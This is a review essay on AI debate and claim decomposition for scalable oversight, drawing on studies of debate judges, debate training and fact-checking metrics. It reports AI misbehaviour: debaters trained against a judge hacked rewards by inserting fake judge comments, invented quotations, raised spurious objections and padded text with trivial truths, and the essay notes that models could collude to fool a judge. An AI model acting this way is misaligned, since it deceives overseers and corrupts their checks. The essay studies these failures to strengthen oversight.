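Small models may be poor stand-ins for the people debate is supposed to help, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across five conditions and picked ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One topic was supersonic passenger flight. A participant might have to say whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or had only supported exploratory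 research.

Each participant chose one of two statements, read an exchange about them and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Both copies could introduce any facts, including in reply to each other, but the judges had no source text to check them against.

Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant. They report the rise as statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so if everyone had guessed after the debate, that alone would be expected to produce more than half of the gain. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and random guessing would do at least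 that well about 9% of the time. The final nine-point gap between the groups could also be due to chance, given their size.

The study also has results on how to collect answers. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all readers, so a yes/no format that doesn't record confidence loses useful information. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised the share of correct group decisions from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no improvement.

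The model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models knew far more about the topics than the participants did, so their accuracy could improve less and fall further. It is therefore risky to assume that a result from model judges applies to people, whether or not the result favours debate.

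Carro and colleagues also made each debater argue coherently from a broad view of the topic, either true or false. They wanted to stop the two sides from drifting into saying the same thing in different words. The rule makes the experiment cleaner, but it probably removes some of the shifting meanings that gave dishonest debaters an advantage in OpenAI's debates between people.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

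Prompted debaters have had little chance to learn what persuades a particular judge. Training gives them that chance, which could make them better at exposing errors or better at fooling the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and others trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions and found that a model judge became more accurate. Their debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

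In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on rewards from an AI judge. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to earn those rewards without doing the task well. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers and stayed unchanged throughout training.

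In the debate version, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. The experimenters had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

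Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments in the judge's or a critic's voice, and partway through training about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more for tasks without known answers, where nobody would know when to stop training.

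In some critiques, Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified, as an honest opponent should, and the judge found this convincing. But he also quibbled over the wording of problems, whether or not Alice was right.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or accused her of misreading the question. The economic models don't allow forged facts, but this judge was too weak to enforce that rule. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no reply, although she too turned to capital letters and accusations.

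In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle error may take more to explain. In a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can whether or not his client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, since only Alice's first solution is used after training. They admit that his actual critiques fell short of this ideal and that limiting him may suppress real objections.

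A critic that knows where an error is may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately, but when they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

A similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a less reassuring result. The proposer's accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In early runs of this kind, some critics first said a solution seemed correct, then condemned it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer kept improving. Kenton and colleagues think the results may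 differ because the models started at different levels. The model used by Wells and others could already solve most of its problems, so Kenton and colleagues suspect it had to be weakened by limiting its reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and others (2026) imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic added little. Kenton and colleagues found that critics with fixed weights did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Picking the best of several responses can only find tricks that a model already produces occasionally, while training can develop new ones. A fixed critic may therefore look adequate until the proposer learns tricks that it misses.

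All of this depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They expect debate training to work only if it starts before the models are misaligned enough to collude.

### Letting a model choose the split

The debaters in these experiments wrote free text, so they could sway a judge through tone, length and wording as well as through what they chose to include. None of the results isolates the effect of the choices a model still has when every question must read "Is it true that X?" To measure the effect of granularity, an experimenter would have to show judges the same argument split into, say, five parts and twenty parts, with the same facts and template.

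Kenton and colleagues came nearest to testing split claims when they told Alice, without a critic, to write her solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Her accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell quickly. They speculate that the format diverted effort from the mathematics. But the judge still read the whole solution and gave one verdict, so we can infer little from the result about people who check the steps one by one.

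In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) let a model split claims in what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. Small language models played the prover (Alice in the theory) and the estimator (Bob) in debates over claims about long texts, and a stronger model answered the last sub-claim in place of a person.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In one transcript, the first sub-claim did not represent the original claim, the second was barely related to the first, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the text.

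Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to this kind of training, and that the problem is structural rather than one of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The main experiment used models with only one billion parameters and ran for at most 100 rounds, with the prover updated every fifth round. The prover barely changed from its starting point, so the experiment can't show how the incentives would have affected its behavior. Larger versions with three and eight billion parameters didn't clearly learn either, but Guan and Hou themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes.

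Guan and Hou's version also leaves out an important part of the protocol. In the theory, Bob rates every combination of sub-claims, but their estimator rated each sub-claim separately. Separate ratings can't represent a suspicion that one of the sub-claims is false when it's unclear which one, so even a well-trained estimator would have lacked the main defence against obfuscated arguments.

They did not report how often the debates led to the right final answer, and they did not measure obfuscation. They recommend first making the leaf answers reliable and the splits coherent, then training the two sides together, and only then trying deep trees with hidden flaws.

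## Experiments on claim splitting in automated fact-checking

Experiments on automated fact-checking show more directly than the debate experiments how the choice of sub-claims affects a verdict. Fact-checking systems split a text into small claims, check each one and combine the results, so researchers can run the same text through several splitters and compare the scores. But most of the checkers are language models rather than people, and the splitters usually aren't rewarded for misleading them.

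### From a text to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that much later work uses or revises. They wanted to know how accurately language models write, so they asked three models for biographies of 183 people. The automated version works like this:

1. A language model breaks the text into short statements, each with one piece of information.
2. The system searches a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia, for passages about each statement.
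3. A second model labels each statement as supported or not supported by those passages.
4. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements.

This score is called factual precision. In the original study, a model drafted the split, one group of people revised it, and another group checked and labelled the statements. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 statements each and scored 58.3% on average. InstructGPT, an older model, scored 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

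Every statement counts equally, so a wrong profession lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. Omissions don't affect the score either. A report that lists the thirty-nine tests an update passed and leaves out the one it failed has a precision of 100%.

### One text, several splitters

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) scored biographies of 500 people written by each of twelve models, changing only the splitter. The table shows scores for four of their splitters, averaged across all twelve models and separately for two of the models.

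| Splitter | Sub-claims per biography | Average score | Alpaca 65B | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE project | 20.2 | 33.0% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Prompt from FActScore | 32.6 | 35.3% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Program that follows the grammar | 33.2 | 24.1% | 36.5% | 31.5% |

The grammar-based program scored much lower than the others, partly because it produced statements such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The three prompts gave similar averages, even though one produced more than twice as many sub-claims as another. But the choice of prompt could still change how two models compared. Alpaca and InstructGPT scored almost the same with the WiCE prompt, while Alpaca led by about four points with the prompt that split most finely. Someone who chose the splitter after seeing the results could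 report whichever comparison suited them.

People don't always agree with models about where to split either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of them.

### When splitting makes a checker less accurate

Wanner and colleagues preferred the splitter that produced the most sub-claims faithful to the original text, because small claims make errors easier to locate. But a split that helps locate errors may not help a checker reach a verdict. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared verdicts on whole claims with verdicts on the same claims after splitting. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%.

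On claims from Wikipedia, AlignScore, a weak checker, improved from 54.8% to 56.9% when the FActScore prompt split each claim into about four parts. MiniCheck, a stronger checker, fell from 80.0% to 71.1% with the same splits. The 2024 paper *MiniCheck* had also reported no consistent benefit from splitting, which made checking two to four times as expensive.

Hu and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each one requires another search for evidence and adds another chance of error. In their notation, A is the checker's accuracy, e is the chance that a search for the whole claim goes wrong, and E is the combined chance of errors from splitting and from all the separate searches:

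- Accuracy without splitting: A(whole) × (1 − e)
- Accuracy with splitting: A(parts) × (1 − E)

As an invented example, suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker correctly judges 60% of whole claims and 75% of small ones, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to about 64%. If a strong checker correctly judges 90% of whole claims and 92% of small ones, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 86% to 78%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

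The way they combined the scores probably made the losses worse. Their system scored each sub-claim from 0 to 1, took the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), and passed the claim if the result was above 0.5. If three sub-claims of a true claim score 0.9 and a fourth wrongly scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.30, so the system rejects the claim because of a single mistake.

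In another experiment, Hu and colleagues built texts of one to nine sentences and told a model to split each into an exact number of sub-claims. Splitting single sentences into more sub-claims made the verdicts worse. For nine-sentence texts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six sub-claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

The best size for a sub-claim also depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that one checker was most confident when each sub-claim contained two pieces of information rather than one. They trained a small program to decide whether to split each sub-claim again, rewarding it when a split made the checker more confident. They report gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

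Lu and colleagues rewarded confidence because nobody had labelled the new sub-claims as true or false. This made sense in their experiments, where confidence and accuracy were strongly correlated. But rewarding a model for making a human verifier confident would help her only if she tends to be right when she feels sure.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, which raised the F1 score by 0.06 on one dataset. When every sub-claim came with the evidence collected for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by 0.07. For the system administrator, this would mean getting the relevant log or test result with each question, rather than one large folder for all of them.

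### Padding with trivial truths

Suppose a text contains ten claims and six are true, so its precision is 60%. If the writer adds ten true but trivial claims, such as "the update has a version number", 16 of 20 claims are true and the precision rises to 80%, but all four errors remain.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can easily learn to pad their text with claims that are easy to verify. They trained two models to write biographies, one by stating the obvious and the other by repeating easy facts, and scored the results with FActScore. They also tested a filter, CORE, that removes such claims before scoring.

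| Writer of the biographies | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than Mistral, its statements of the obvious easily outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies. Padding could also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals.

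The filter starts with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A model estimates how likely each sub-claim is given those statements, and the filter gives the sub-claim a weight of −log(probability). A sub-claim that is 90% likely gets a weight of about 0.1, and one that is 1% likely gets about 4.6. The filter then chooses the set of sub-claims with the highest total weight in which no sub-claim implies another. This removes repetitions, and another rule removes sub-claims that follow from the list.

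The weights also make it harder to exploit how finely claims are split. A text that claims a coin landed on both heads and tails is false, but if the splitter turns it into "it landed on heads" and "it landed on tails", one of the two is true and the text gets half credit. The combined claim is so unlikely that its weight exceeds the total weight of its two parts, so the filter keeps it whole and the text scores zero.

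Jiang and colleagues warn that the filter won't stop every attempt to inflate a score, and it depends on other models correctly judging which claims are obvious and which follow from others. The filter also lowered the score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%.

Padding can change a verdict under the harmonic mean as well as under a majority rule. In the earlier example, three sub-claims scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1. If the 0.1 is correct this time, the text contains a real error. But adding seven trivial claims that each score 0.9 raises the harmonic mean from 0.30 to 0.52, and the text passes. A person would probably notice the padding, but that doesn't change the verdict if a fixed rule only counts her answers.

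Systems still differ in how they combine the verdicts on sub-claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires every sub-claim to be supported, while *CREDENCE* (2026) takes the most common label among them. *CREDENCE* points out that when a checker judges a whole claim, strong evidence for two of its parts can outweigh evidence against the third. Splitting should prevent this, but under a majority rule, a claim with two supported parts and one contradicted part is still labelled as supported.

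### Claims cut from their context

A very small claim can omit words that the original meaning depended on. Suppose a report says, "On the test machines, the update restored every backup", and a splitter produces "The update restored every backup". The new claim is easy to understand, but it is now about all machines. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) therefore requires that a claim be understandable alone and mean the same thing alone as it does in context. The shortened claim meets only the first requirement.

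Putting context back can cause problems. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should stand alone but contain as little extra information as possible. For example, if two people are called Ann Lee, "Ann Lee won the prize" is ambiguous. "Ann Lee, the chemist born in Leeds in 1950, won the prize" identifies her, but if she was born in 1951, a checker may reject the whole claim even though she won the prize. Gunjal and Durrett report that claims with just enough context do well in such ambiguous cases. When the model under examination writes the context, it can also reintroduce loaded descriptions such as "the thoroughly tested update".

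Splitters can also lose the relations between claims. Hu and colleagues found sub-claims that left out causes, comparisons and contrasts. For example, a splitter might turn "Sales rose because the price fell" into "sales rose" and "the price fell", which can both be true even if the lower price didn't cause the rise in sales.

Recent splitters seem to make few such errors on ordinary texts. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 model-written sub-claims against the original answers. One misstated its source, 13 lacked necessary context, and the splitter had left out three claims. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, had problems in 11 of 120 splits, mostly minor. Correcting those 11 by hand changed the scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 splits.

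These figures are reassuring about splitters meant to represent a text faithfully, but they don't measure how often a model would distort a claim if it had an incentive to.

Models can also find and repair some bad splits. Hu and colleagues had a model check a split for errors and then revise it. On one set of longer answers, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with the FActScore prompt, which tended to split too finely. A prompt that had worked better before revision gained only about one point.

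*DecMetrics* (2025) tests whether a split is complete by rejoining the sub-claims and having a model estimate whether they support the original claim. In principle, this would catch the missing "because". The test works best when the original text contains the whole argument. If a model only states that an update is safe and then lists its reasons, the test depends on judging whether those reasons establish safety, which Ought's participants often got wrong.

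### True statements in a misleading order

A text can also mislead when every sub-claim is true and keeps its meaning. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike is violent, the two break up, and Amy later goes out with another man. If a summary mentions her outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, and part of the blame shifts to her.

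MontageLie is a test set built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in which the events happened in the shuffled order. In the hardest versions, only 5–15% of pairs of events were in the wrong order. With ten events there are 45 pairs, so three to six of them would be reversed.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well checkers could tell true summaries from shuffled ones. Their measure, AUC, is roughly the chance that a checker gives the true version the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, got 50.5%. The same model got 64.2% when it read each summary as a whole, the best result among the existing methods. The checkers were small or are now outdated, so a current model reading the whole text might do much better. A better model wouldn't help FActScore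 much, though, because none of its questions is about the order of events.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks each statement, puts the true events in the order given by the source and in the order given by the text, and compares the two orders. The formula is

score = α × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are true),

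where α is the share of events among all the statements. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text contains six events and four descriptions, all of them true, but six of the 15 pairs of events are reversed. The order score is 0.6, so the text gets 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, where FActScore would give it 1.

DoveScore scored 65.3% on MontageLie, far above FActScore but only about one point above the best checker that read whole summaries. On the hardest versions, it did slightly worse than the best of those checkers. A model wrote all the stories in the test set, so they may differ from misleading texts that people write.

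A model can use the same trick in a list of yes/no questions. Suppose testers restored a backup successfully, and a developer rewrote the backup code a week later. The model can ask the administrator, "Is it true that the developer rewrote the backup code?" and then, "Is it true that testers restored a backup?" She truthfully answers "yes" to both and may assume that the test covered the new code. An opponent could remedy this within the same fixed wording by adding, "Is it true that the test took place after the rewrite?"

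Checking order addresses only one way to mislead with true statements, and it doesn't detect facts that a text leaves out. *Lying with Truths*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is also about deception with true statements.

### From model checkers to people

Some of these results would hold for any checker. Trivial claims raise the share of true answers even if every answer is correct, and questions about single events can't reveal that two events are in the wrong order. If a careful person answered the same questions and her answers were combined by the same rule, the verdict would be wrong in the same way. She could avoid this only if she could see the whole list of questions and object to it.

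The results on granularity are harder to apply to people. The best level of splitting varies even among model checkers, and people have their own limits, such as getting tired after forty questions. A person who knows much less than the model may resemble a weak checker, in which case splitting might help her. But the weak checkers in these experiments received honest splits, and the psychological studies of unpacking found that a list of parts can shift people's judgements even when the facts stay the same.

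Researchers have had people check model-split claims, although mostly for other purposes. In the original FActScore study, pairs of freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88–96% of the labels, depending on which model had written the biographies. Their judgements were much more consistent than those in Ought's trial, but they were looking up facts about people in Wikipedia, while Ought's participants judged whether a piece of evidence supported a conclusion. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 statements from PerplexityAI that people had labelled as unsupported and found that three of the labels were wrong.

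Splitting may also help people reach better verdicts. Hu and colleagues cite 2020 work by Fan and others in which briefs based on split claims helped online workers check facts more accurately. Those briefs were meant to help the workers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model chose the sub-claims to win approval.

In the 2026 hand-checks in VetScore and the study of 410 sub-claims, people compared each split with the text it came from, but they didn't judge whether the same text was true under different splits.
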